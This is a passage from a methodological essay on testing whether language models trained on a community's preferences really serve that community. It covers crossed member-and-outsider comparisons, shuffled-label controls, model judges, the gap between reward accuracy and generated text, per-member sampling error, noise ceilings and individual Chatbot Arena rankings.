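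### Which risks a community's model shares

Kirk and colleagues say that models for small, specific communities share many of these risks and benefits. The clearest shared risk is isolation. The model that Kumar and colleagues trained on Reddit votes recommended mostly conservative news sources to a user of r/Conservative, and it would do the same for every member who asked. Members who share a model may also reinforce one another's impression that its slant is normal. But a member who disagrees with the community will keep encountering its views, which a personal model might never present.

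Using one model for a whole community also means making assumptions about its members. Treating every gardener on the forum as someone who prefers brevity is a form of the profiling that Kirk and colleagues warn about. The four who don't share that preference have no personal record to correct the assumption, so they would have to state their own preference each time. Kirk and colleagues fear that minorities in general will bear more of the effort of adapting such systems.

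A pooled model poses a smaller privacy risk than an individually personalised one because it keeps no profile of the person asking, but outsiders may still infer members' beliefs, as Kumar and colleagues warned. MaxMin training needs a record that links each person's choices, while pairwise calibration does not. A pooled model is also less able to manipulate people because it cannot tailor an argument to one member's known weaknesses, though it can tailor one to the weaknesses of the whole group.

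Shared standards are easier to maintain within a community than between communities. An auditor could test one model for each of a few hundred forums, but could hardly test one for each member. Members of a gardening forum can also compare answers and report a mistake that affects them all. Two forums could still get contradictory answers to the same factual question if their members reward different claims, so a community's model needs the same fixed accuracy requirements as a personal one.

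## Testing whether the gain belongs to the community

A community's own model costs money to train and shares some of the risks of a personal one, so it should give members something a good general model would not. The usual evidence is that members prefer its answers to the generic model's. But training on members' choices also teaches a model things almost anyone would like, such as writing clearly or not repeating itself. If the gardening forum's model wins 60 per cent of comparisons with the generic model, it may have learned the forum's taste, or it may just write better.

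### Members and outsiders as judges

To help tell these explanations apart, the developer can show the same pairs of answers to forum members and to people who have never visited the forum, then compare the win rates. If the model just writes better, both groups should prefer it about equally often. The table gives three possible outcomes.

| Forum's model against the generic one | Win rate among members (%) | Win rate among outsiders (%) | Difference (points) |
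|---|---|---|---|
| Better for nearly everyone | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Suited to the community | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Disliked by outsiders | 50 | 35 | 15 |

In the first case, only 2 points are specific to the community, and the developer might as well offer the model to everyone. In the second, 15 points are specific, and outsiders prefer the generic model. The difference is also 15 points in the third case, but members gain nothing because they like the two models equally. A developer therefore needs to report the members' win rate as well as the difference.

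To measure the first difference to within 2 points either way, the developer would need about 4,600 independent comparisons from each group. With 100 from each, the margin of error is about 14 points, so even a 15-point difference would barely exceed it. The same difference in points also corresponds to a larger reward gap when the percentages are further from 50. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the step from 58 to 60 per cent is a reward gap of 0.08, while the step from 93 to 95 per cent is a gap of 0.36.

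Outsiders may also pay less attention to answers about gardening. If a third of them choose at random, their measured win rate falls from 60 per cent to 57, which is 3 points below the members' rate even though the model suits attentive people in both groups equally well.

The developer can get round this problem by also training a model for the houseplant forum and having members of both forums compare the two models directly. Suppose gardeners choose the gardening model 57 per cent of the time and houseplant members choose it 45 per cent of the time. Each forum then prefers its own model. Careless choices could not put the two groups on opposite sides of 50 per cent, because they pull both figures towards it, and better writing could not, because it moves both figures the same way. If the figures were 62 and 58 per cent instead, the gardening model's advantage would come mostly from better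 writing. It would win 60 per cent of comparisons on average, and the match between model and forum would only raise the gardeners' figure by 2 points and lower the houseplant members' by 2.

Two forums with similar tastes may show no such reversal even if each model has learned its forum's taste perfectly. The result depends on which other community the developer picks, so trying several is worthwhile. Even a clear reversal is only an average result across each forum's members.

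### Wrong labels and shuffled labels

The simplest wrong-community control for a community-labelled model is to change the label. When Kumar and colleagues gave their model a random subreddit's name, its answers did worse than those it gave under the right name. But a wrong label may make the answers worse by misleading the model, even if the right label adds nothing. The developer should therefore also test the model with no label. If it does as well without a label as with the right one, the right label is not improving its answers.

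Switching communities can change the subject matter as well as the preferences. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) raises this objection to tests that replace a user's history with someone else's. A drop in performance could come from the change in subject matter, so it does not prove that the model was using anything personal. The paper cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), who gave a model other users' texts that were relevant to the question. On the LaMP benchmark, these texts helped with two tasks and hurt with four, so relevance alone can sometimes produce a gain.

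*Less Is Personal* (2026) describes a stricter replacement. For each of a user's records, the method looks for three records by other people that are similar in content and in relevance to the question. It drops any record without three matches, so the result applies only to the records that remain. A gardening forum would face the same limit, because its most distinctive threads are the least likely to have counterparts elsewhere.

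Labels can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to what they name, such as by adding parameters. To check for this, the developer randomly assigns members to made-up communities of the original sizes and retrains the model. The real labels should outperform these shuffled ones, but in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment with demographic groups, they did not. The developer keeps each member's comparisons together when shuffling, because otherwise every made-up community would contain part of each member's record. Any benefit from recognising individuals would then be wrongly attributed to the real community labels.

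*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) randomises its simulated users' preferences. Each user has a trait, such as enthusiasm, that shows in how they write prompts. A hidden table randomly assigns each trait a preference for a kind of answer, so enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in the next. A judge biased towards persuasive answers will therefore favour a model in some runs and penalise it equally in others. Ties aside, a model that ignores users' histories must win half of its comparisons on average, however biased the judge is.

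The best method in their tests won about 64 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, or 1.79 for every loss. Stereotypes about enthusiastic people could not have helped, so the method must have learned the tastes from feedback. A developer cannot reassign a real forum's tastes in this way, but can use simulated users with random tastes to check whether a training method and a judge can detect a taste at all.

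### Equal data and neutral prompts

A large forum's model may beat a small forum's model only because it had more training data. The models should start from the same base model and be trained on the same number of preference pairs from the same number of people, which usually means cutting the larger sets down to the size of the smallest. The generic model should be matched in the same way, so if the forum's model has had an extra round of training, the generic model should have one too, on pairs from people at large.

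The choice of test questions can also understate or exaggerate the benefit of a forum's own model. If a question contains the forum's jargon, the generic model can infer the community and adapt, which makes the forum's model look less useful than it is. Lin and Wei's models, for example, could identify most Reddit communities from the text alone. Questions about a forum's subject can exaggerate the benefit. A car forum's model may give poor advice on roses because its training data contained no gardening, and the gardening forum's model would then score higher without having learned anything about its members' preferences.

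Questions that people ask on both forums, such as how often to water a fern, avoid both problems. To find them, the developer can train a classifier to guess which forum a question came from, then keep only the questions on which it does little better than chance.

### Answers that differ enough

These controls cannot detect a preference that the training comparisons never test. If every candidate answer about roses is four paragraphs long, gardeners who want two sentences cannot show it. They will choose by accuracy or tone, much as outsiders would, so two forums' models may be similar even though their members' preferences differ.

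Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this can easily happen with values. They showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday prompts with four answers each, three of which they had chosen to differ in values. One prompt might have a religious answer, a secular one and one in between. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models leaned so consistently towards secular values and self-expression that their answers matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people.

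Developers usually collect candidate answers by sampling several times from models like these. On average, only 15 per cent of these sets of four contained an answer with traditional values. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers together, representing diverse values, the share rose to 60 per cent. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

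To measure the effect on training, they also tuned Llama models on pairs of answers that a judge based on GPT-4o had labelled according to one value at a time. Models tuned on answers from ordinary sampling did little better than chance against the originals, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models tuned on the more varied answers won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Training on real people's choices would probably produce smaller gains, because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, and it applied a single value throughout. But the judge was the same for every sampling method, so comparing the methods is still informative.

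The team used this sampling to build the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single question. The median participant had 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. Researchers could use the data for a crossed test between countries, with people from each country judging both countries' models, although a country is a much looser community than a forum.

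People disagree more about deliberately varied answers than about the answers they ordinarily get. That helps in training data, but in the final test the judges should see what the models actually write. If two communities' models write nearly the same thing, the members would lose little by sharing one model.

### What to ask the judges

The comparison between members and outsiders works only if people are asked which answer they prefer, not which one the community would upvote. If asked about upvotes, an outsider who knows that the gardening forum likes brief answers will pick the brief answer as often as a member would. The difference between the groups would then disappear, even if the model had learned the forum's taste perfectly.

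If a model will post on the forum, the developer can still ask judges about upvotes, but should then use judges who know the forum well and compare the forum's model with one trained on another community's preferences.

Members might also favour a model because they know it is theirs, so the answers should appear unlabelled and in random order. It also helps to split the question, as in *Less Is Personal*, where human judges say separately whether an answer does the task, whether it fits the user's style and which answer they prefer overall. If the forum's model does better only on the task, its gain is probably general.

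### Model judges in place of members

Many evaluations ask a language model to judge as a particular person would. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) compared such judgements with real people's choices in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*. They gave GPT-4 a description of a person and two options, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 picked the person's actual choice in 73 per cent of cases on PRISM, 63 per cent on an opinion survey and 59 per cent on a set of reactions to news stories.

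GPT-4 also rated its own certainty. It was right in 91 per cent of the PRISM cases where it rated its certainty at least 80 out of 100, but there were only 120 such cases out of 991. A developer who kept only these verdicts would be testing the model on the people who are easiest to predict.

The descriptions may have contributed very little on PRISM. When Dong, Hu and Collier reduced each description to its least important feature, GPT-4 still got 73 per cent right on PRISM, although it fell from 63 to 59 per cent on the survey. GPT-4 therefore seems to succeed on PRISM by recognising answers that most people prefer, and a crossed test is meant to subtract this general quality. On the survey, the majority verdict of human annotators who read the same descriptions was right in 63 per cent of 300 cases, against 62 per cent for GPT-4. Both probably had too little information about the person.

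More recent studies report much higher agreement, but on easier questions. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90 per cent of cases. The annotators were computer science students judging which answer was more personalised and useful for somebody else's profile. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), agreement reached 97.5 per cent when the humans and the model scored answers against the same written list of a person's requirements. A model can evidently apply preferences that someone has written down, but members of a forum have seldom done so.

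Real users' satisfaction is much harder to predict. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports a test with users of a system that writes personalised research reports. Four model judges received the same papers and highlights as the users, along with six worked examples, and predicted which parts of the output each user would dislike. Their predictions were no better than always giving the more common answer.

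Model judges also readily give high personalisation ratings to answers that only sound personalised. Spohn and colleagues told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge model's rating for personalisation rose from 1.9 to 8.9 out of 10, while its rating for quality fell from 8.1 to 6.5. A forum's model that began every answer with "as we gardeners know" might get a high personalisation rating for the same reason.

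*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found the same weakness in several open-weight judges. They gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned something about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, but this made little difference to human annotators' ratings. The annotators rated 54.6 per cent of personalised answers no better than generic ones, and every model judge rated personalised answers more favourably than they did. The best judge's ratings correlated with the annotators' at only about 0.37, but the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.33, so no judge could have matched them closely. The annotators were also judging on behalf of someone else, so the study doesn't show what the users themselves would have thought.

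If the community is a profession, a model judge may judge more like an outsider than a member. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), a model judge agreed with lay people 80 per cent of the time on questions about diet and mental health, significantly more often than with experts. Asking it to judge as an expert raised its agreement with experts and lowered its agreement with lay people to 76 per cent. Such instructions are risky in a crossed test, where the model would have to play both members and outsiders. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models tend to exaggerate how groups differ, and this alone could create a gap between the simulated members and outsiders.

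Training a judge on the community's own choices may work better. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train judges to predict what share of a population prefers an answer. For each recorded choice, the judge earns a reward of

1 − (p − y)²

where p is the predicted share and y is 1 if the person chose the answer and 0 if not. If 60 per cent of people choose it, a prediction of 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, while a prediction of 1 earns only 0.6. The true share is therefore the best prediction, even though each person makes a single choice. For one small model, this training reduced the mean squared error to 0.076, compared with 0.084 for the best of the simpler methods.

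However, the "population" was another language model playing randomly chosen characters, so the method still has to be validated on human communities. A developer would also have to keep some members and questions out of the judge's training. Otherwise the judge might give the forum's model high scores for repeating patterns that both had learned from the same data.

### Reward accuracy and the answers people get

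An easier test needs no new judgements. The developer holds back some of the members' preference pairs and counts how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Most comparisons of personalisation methods rely on this figure, but *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be a poor guide to the quality of the answers people will read.

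They studied reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged and uses the reward model while the text is being written. At each step, the system takes the likeliest next words or word pieces and picks the one with the highest value of

log-probability + λ × reward

where λ sets how much the reward counts. Their first new measure, policy accuracy, is the share of held-back pairs for which this combined score ranks the preferred answer higher. On summaries of Reddit posts, methods with higher reward accuracy had only slightly higher policy accuracy. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 would mean that both measures put the methods in the same order.

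Policy accuracy is still measured on existing texts. To test newly generated text, Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and the titles of their papers. In each preference pair, the rejected title comes from a paper with a similar abstract. The system also writes its own title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words that title shares with the researcher's. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter language model. GenARM is a pooled reward model designed to guide text generation word by word, while LoRE gives each user personal weights.

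| Method | Reward accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy (%) | Word overlap with the author's title (ROUGE-1) | Win rate over no guidance, judged by the method's own reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 45.5 | – |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0 | 69.1 | 46.0 | 99.9 |
| GenARM | 83.9 | 72.1 | 45.2 | 99.8 |
| LoRE | 65.6 | 71.0 | 46.0 | 73.7 |
| Similar examples from the user's record, in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 | – |

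The pooled reward model and LoRE were almost 20 points apart in reward accuracy, yet the titles generated with them were equally close to the ones the authors wrote. Perhaps the rewards seldom changed which word the system picked, since both methods scored only half a point more than no guidance. In that case, the result is better evidence about this kind of decoding than about reward models in general. Rezk and colleagues chose this decoding method because tuning a separate language model for every user would cost too much. A community can more easily afford a tuned model, and reward accuracy may matter more for tuning.

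The last column shows that GenARM's own reward model scored the guided titles higher than the unguided ones almost every time, although the guided titles were slightly further from the authors' titles. A reward model that has guided a forum's model should therefore not be used to evaluate it.

Personal taste may matter little in Pref-LaMP. A reader can often tell which title belongs to an abstract from the subject alone, which would explain why a pooled reward model did so well. The best method in the table put examples from the user's record in the prompt, but titles by other researchers in the same field might have helped just as much.

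Before it trains anything, the gardening forum could try something similar by putting a few of its most-liked answers in the generic model's prompt. The forum does not need a tuned model if members like the prompted model's answers just as much.

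## Measuring how each member fares

Suppose members prefer the gardening forum's model to the generic one in 58 per cent of comparisons. All ten gardeners might prefer it about 58 per cent of the time. Or the six who like brevity might prefer it 70 per cent of the time and the four who want full answers only 40 per cent (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58), in which case those four would be better off with the generic model.

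In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind on DSP, a dataset with common and rare styles of preference. A pooled reward model predicted 71.7 per cent of choices correctly overall and 78.8 per cent for the common styles, but only 31.5 per cent for the rare ones. Random guessing would be right half the time, so reversing the model's predictions would have served the minority better. The figures imply that only about 15 per cent of the test choices came from the minority, too few to lower the average much.

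Personalisation did not always help minority users. VPL predicted their preferences correctly 31 per cent of the time and GPO 34 per cent, while Li and colleagues' mixed loss reached 70 per cent. Zhao and colleagues' method trains a reward model for each group and then a single model to reproduce the reward models' predictions. It reached 74.5 per cent for the minority and left accuracy for the majority almost unchanged, at 78.7 per cent.

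### Reporting more than the average

The most informative report shows the whole distribution of members' results. It is also useful to summarise the share of members who are better off than they would be with the generic model, and the average result for the worst-served tenth of members. The example of three forums with the same average result shows why a developer needs both summaries.

| Members' win rates over the generic model | Average (%) | Members better off (%) | Worst-served tenth (%) |
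|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 58% | 58 | 100 | 58 |
| Nine at 60%, one at 40% | 58 | 90 | 40 |
| Six at 70%, four at 40% | 58 | 60 | 40 |

Looking at the worst-served tenth of members is a milder version of the worst-off criterion, and in a large community the result depends less on any single person. "Better off" here means only that a member prefers the model more often than not. Like any win rate, this ignores how strong a preference is, so it helps to ask members about that too.

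Each member should also have equal weight, however many comparisons they make. If each of the six judges 100 pairs and each of the four judges 25, the average accuracy over all comparisons is 66 per cent. If those counts are swapped, it is 48 per cent, and the model appears to have failed. The average over members is 58 per cent in both cases. Cai and colleagues weight members equally by calculating each user's accuracy before averaging over users.

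Accuracy can vary widely between groups even when the two kinds of average match, so the distribution is needed as well. In *P-GenRM*, groups of PRISM users contributed between 18 and 930 samples each. Accuracy was 65.2 per cent with equal weight per group and 65.3 per cent with equal weight per sample, which the paper presents as a sign that the model does not favour majority groups. The match does show that the model was not systematically more accurate for large groups than for small ones, but the two averages would also match if accuracy were very high for half of the small groups and very low for the other half.

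### Members absent from training

Many evaluations test the model on held-out prompts, but the same people's choices appear in both the training and the test data. A good score therefore shows that the model can predict new choices by people it was trained on. It doesn't show how well the model would serve someone who joins the forum later, because a member-level model may only have learned patterns specific to the members in its training data.

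To test this, the developer has to hold back some members' choices from training entirely. Orlikowski and colleagues did so in their tests on new raters, but the same text could appear in both the training and test sets, rated by different people. A model might then do well partly by remembering how others had rated that text. Holding back both members and prompts avoids this, but leaves less data for training.

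A member-level model that first needs a few choices from each new member must be tested on that member's other choices. *PerSPL* (2026) did this with users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. The models received 25 comparisons from each of 19 known users and 12 from each of 19 new ones.

With so few new users, the result depends heavily on who they are. If accuracy varied between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for 19 of them would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, however many comparisons each supplied. Cai and colleagues repeated their experiments 20 times with different divisions into known and new users. This reduces the effect of any one division, but it doesn't add people to the sample. The sample also leaves out members who never vote, whom the developer would have to recruit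 separately.

### Sampling error in one member's results

If a member's true win rate is w, the standard error after n independent comparisons is

√(w(1 − w) / n)

When a member's preference rate is near 50 per cent, its standard error is about 10 percentage points with 25 comparisons and 5 with 100. A gardener who truly prefers the forum's model 40 per cent of the time could easily have a measured rate anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent after 25 comparisons. Even 100 comparisons would barely establish that this gardener is worse off.

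Sampling error makes members look more different than they are. If every member of a community had a true win rate of 58 per cent and judged 25 pairs, about a fifth of them would score below 50 per cent and appear worse off. With 100 pairs each, about 4 per cent would.

Selecting the worst-served tenth of members by their scores also picks some who scored low by chance, as may have happened in the tests by Cai and colleagues. Suppose true win rates in a large community follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 58 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points. The tenth with the lowest true win rates would average about 40 per cent. If each member's score came from 25 comparisons, the tenth with the lowest scores would average about 33 per cent.

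The developer could instead use one set of comparisons to pick the worst-served tenth and another to measure how they fare. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) uses this kind of split to study the opposite error, in which the top model on a leaderboard owes part of its score to luck. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the model that came first on one half of the tasks scored 1.96 points lower on the other half, on average. In the community above, fresh comparisons would put the chosen tenth at about 46 per cent. That is too high for the members who are truly worst served, because some of the chosen tenth were only unlucky the first time, so the true figure lies between 46 per cent and the earlier estimate.

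It is better to estimate the true spread of members' win rates first, by subtracting the variance due to sampling error from the measured variance, as in partial pooling. After 25 comparisons per member, the measured variance would be about 0.02, and sampling error would account for 0.01 of it. The remaining 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that many common measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups have this upward bias. On one real dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did after they corrected for it. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) notes that the size of the bias can depend on how the analyst divides people into groups. Ten small groups may therefore appear to differ more than two large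 ones, even if the model performs equally well for all of them.

### The noise ceiling

Sampling error shrinks as members judge more pairs, but their inconsistency also limits how accurately anyone can predict a single choice. Suppose a member who sees the same pair on two occasions picks their favourite with probability p each time, independently. They make the same choice twice with probability

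c = p² + (1 − p)²

If a member repeats 85 per cent of their choices, they pick their favourite option with a probability of about 0.92. The best possible predictor always names the favourite, so it is right about 92 per cent of the time. In general, if c is the repeat rate, the highest possible accuracy is (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2. This is higher than the repeat rate because a repeat requires two noisy choices to agree, while a predictor has to match only one.

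This calculation assumes that the member is equally decided about every pair. A member who always makes the same choice on 70 per cent of pairs and picks at random on the rest would also repeat 85 per cent of their choices, but no predictor could be right more than 85 per cent of the time. A repeat rate of 85 per cent therefore puts the ceiling between 85 and 92 per cent. The true ceiling may be lower if members repeat choices because they remember them.

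People may be much less consistent than this. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. They repeated 74 per cent of their strong preferences and 59 per cent of their slight ones. The formula gives a ceiling of at most 80 per cent overall and 85 per cent for strong preferences.

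With only 75 pairs, however, the true repeat rate could be from about 57 to 79 per cent. People could also answer that the two were about the same, which seems to count as a change if they said so only the second time. The study's reward model predicted 72.8 per cent of strong preferences among people it had not trained on, which is closer to the ceiling than to a perfect score.

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the highest accuracy that users' own consistency allows. On the original forum, the six members who prefer brief answers each pick them 82 per cent of the time, and the four who prefer full answers each pick them 95 per cent of the time. The best member-level predictor would be right 87 per cent of the time and the best pooled one 51 per cent, so personalisation could gain up to 36 points. In real data, part of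 such a gap may come from shared tastes that the pooled model has failed to learn, as seemed to happen with the Reddit summaries.

Researchers often estimate a noise ceiling from other people's choices, without asking anyone to repeat a judgement. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), ten people judged the same pairs of sentences, and the majority choice of nine was used to predict the tenth person's choice. The accuracy of this prediction was the lower estimate of the ceiling. Including the tenth person's own vote in the majority gave the upper estimate.

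Predicting each member's choice from the other members' choices works well if people differ only through carelessness, but it treats differences in taste as noise. Suppose six of ten gardeners prefer one answer length, four prefer another, and all of them always choose their favourite. The majority choice of the other nine would predict the six correctly and the four wrongly, for an accuracy of 60 per cent. A member-level model could reach 100 per cent.

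Low agreement between groups of judges is ambiguous for the same reason. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) describes a dataset in which 15 people judged each pair of recordings from commercial speech generators. When the researchers split the 15 at random into two groups, the groups' majorities agreed only 53 per cent of the time. The listeners may have found the recordings hard to tell apart, or they may have had firm preferences that were evenly divided. Asking the same listeners again would help distinguish these explanations.

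Repeated choices also help identify which answer has the higher average reward, which anonymous comparisons could not do. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives a simple estimate of the difference in reward a person gets from two answers. If the person judges the pair d times and picks the first answer W times, the estimate is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W)), which approaches the true difference as d grows. For the original forum, the estimates would on average wrongly favour the brief answer after four repeats per gardener, but correctly favour the full one after five.

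The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking has to detect. Existing datasets rarely contain close to enough repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's 240,000 votes up to January 2024 came from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and few of those votes were repeats.

### Judgements that may not express a preference

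Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should check whether people have stable preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not really hold or had formed on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

PRISM includes 683 cases in which the same person scored answers to nearly identical prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of these cases, but for the median participant the rate was 56 per cent. A few people with many similar prompts and consistent scores could explain the gap, which is another reason to report results per person.

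Forty-four of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as "non-attitudes", where the content gave no basis for a preference. One participant, for example, scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They thought participants had formed a preference on the spot in another 14 cases. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. They attributed four cases to misreading or confusion and considered only one a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

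These proportions describe only the inconsistent scores in PRISM, since all 44 cases had already failed the 15-point test. Scores can also change while preferences stay the same. A participant who becomes stricter may lower every score by 20 points and still rank the answers in the same order. The study therefore doesn't give a noise ceiling for choices between answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. These cases came from only three pairs of prompts, so the rate could be quite different for other pairs.

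Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent raters rated harm about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random error that averages out. But someone who rates nearly everything 100 will look very consistent, which could explain part of the difference in ratings. Removing any large group of raters would also reverse some close verdicts, so removing the same number at random would be a useful control.

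Discarding inconsistent members would be risky for a community. On the original forum, each of the six members who mildly prefer brief answers would repeat 70 per cent of their choices between a brief and a full answer, while each of the other four would repeat 91 per cent. A filter that required 80 per cent would remove the whole majority, and the model would be trained only on the four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing one answer 75 per cent of the time can express a real but weak preference, and they leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also point out that consistency checks miss people who interpret the question differently. If one gardener always took "helpful" to mean detailed and another always took it to mean quick to read, both would pass.

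### Individual rankings on Chatbot Arena

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 language models separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. They then calculated the rank correlation between each user's ranking and the overall one, counting only models the user had voted on.

Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models for each user with two rating methods, Elo and Bradley–Terry. Elo, which comes from chess, starts every model at the same rating and moves points from the loser to the winner after each vote, with larger moves for surprising results. The average correlation between each user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users and that many users have fundamentally different preferences.

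The users had asked an average of 59 questions each. With two models per question and 20 models in all, a typical user met each model about six times, so the standard error of a model's win rate for that user is about 20 points. Suppose all the users shared one ranking, and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points. The expected correlation would then be roughly

spread / √(spread² + error²)

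or between 0.44 and 0.59. The Elo figure of 0.43 is therefore close to what users with identical preferences might produce.

The figure of 0.04 is much too low for this explanation. Both methods used the same votes, so users' tastes cannot explain why the two results differ so much. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths individual ratings towards the overall ranking. However, each user's Elo ratings start equal and change only with that user's votes, so a positive correlation must come from the votes. Bradley–Terry scores are unstable with so little data, and a model that has won all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting score. But such a model would still rank near the top, so instability alone seems unlikely to remove almost all the agreement. There may be a problem in how the scores were fitted or matched to the models.

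**A simulation with one shared ranking.** Gârbacea and colleagues tested their correlations only against zero, the value they would expect if users' rankings had nothing in common with the overall one. They do not report what users with identical preferences would produce. A simulation could supply this figure:

1. Fit one ranking to everybody's votes.
2. Keep the pairs of models that each user actually saw, but draw the winners, and any ties, from the probabilities that the shared ranking implies.
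3. Calculate individual rankings and their correlations with the same code as before.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the simulated averages with the real one.

If the simulated Elo correlations were around 0.43, the real votes would give no evidence of different preferences. If they were around 0.7, much of the divergence would be real. The simulation would also test the Bradley–Terry calculation, which would be at fault if simulated users who share a ranking also had a correlation of 0.04 with that ranking.

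**Split-half reliability.** Another check is to divide each user's votes randomly into two halves, rank the models from each half, and correlate the two rankings. The rankings should agree for users with stable preferences of their own. Suppose the correlation between halves were 0.12. A standard correction for using only half the data gives a reliability of 2 × 0.12 / (1 + 0.12) = 0.21 for the full ranking. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.43 between users' rankings and the overall ranking by the square root of 0.21 gives about 0.93, so users' true rankings would be nearly the same as the overall one. If the correlation between halves were 0.5, the result would be 0.53, and users' preferences would really differ.

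Even a stable difference might reflect a user's questions instead of their taste. One of the 115 users asked mostly about history and government, so that user's ranking partly measures how well the models handle those subjects. To separate taste from subject matter, several users would have to judge answers to the same questions.

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict users' ratings of the models from the topics and style of their questions. Compared with predicting the average ratings for everybody, this reduced the error by 35 per cent for Elo and 12 per cent for Bradley–Terry. Pure noise can't be predicted, so the lower error suggests real differences between users. The evidence is limited, though, because the test included only 18 users. The researchers also chose the design of their networks by the error on those same users, which makes the result look better than it would on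 new ones.

The remaining option is a **hierarchical model**, which estimates the shared ranking and each user's departures from it together. Each model's score for a user is its overall score plus a personal adjustment, and the fit estimates how much these adjustments vary. If the estimated variation is close to zero, users' apparent differences are mostly noise. Partial pooling keeps the adjustments small for users with few votes.

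Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, fitted a model of this kind to demographic groups in the United States and Britain. They asked 23,404 people to compare 28 language models and estimated adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. Age mattered most, with a language model's rank in an age group differing from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over.

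The study has 119,890 judgements on five questions, or about one comparison per person. That is enough to estimate how groups differ, but not how much people of the same age differ from one another. Chatbot Arena's most active users provide more data per person, but only 38 were left after *PerSPL* dropped ties and required 25 training comparisons from each user.
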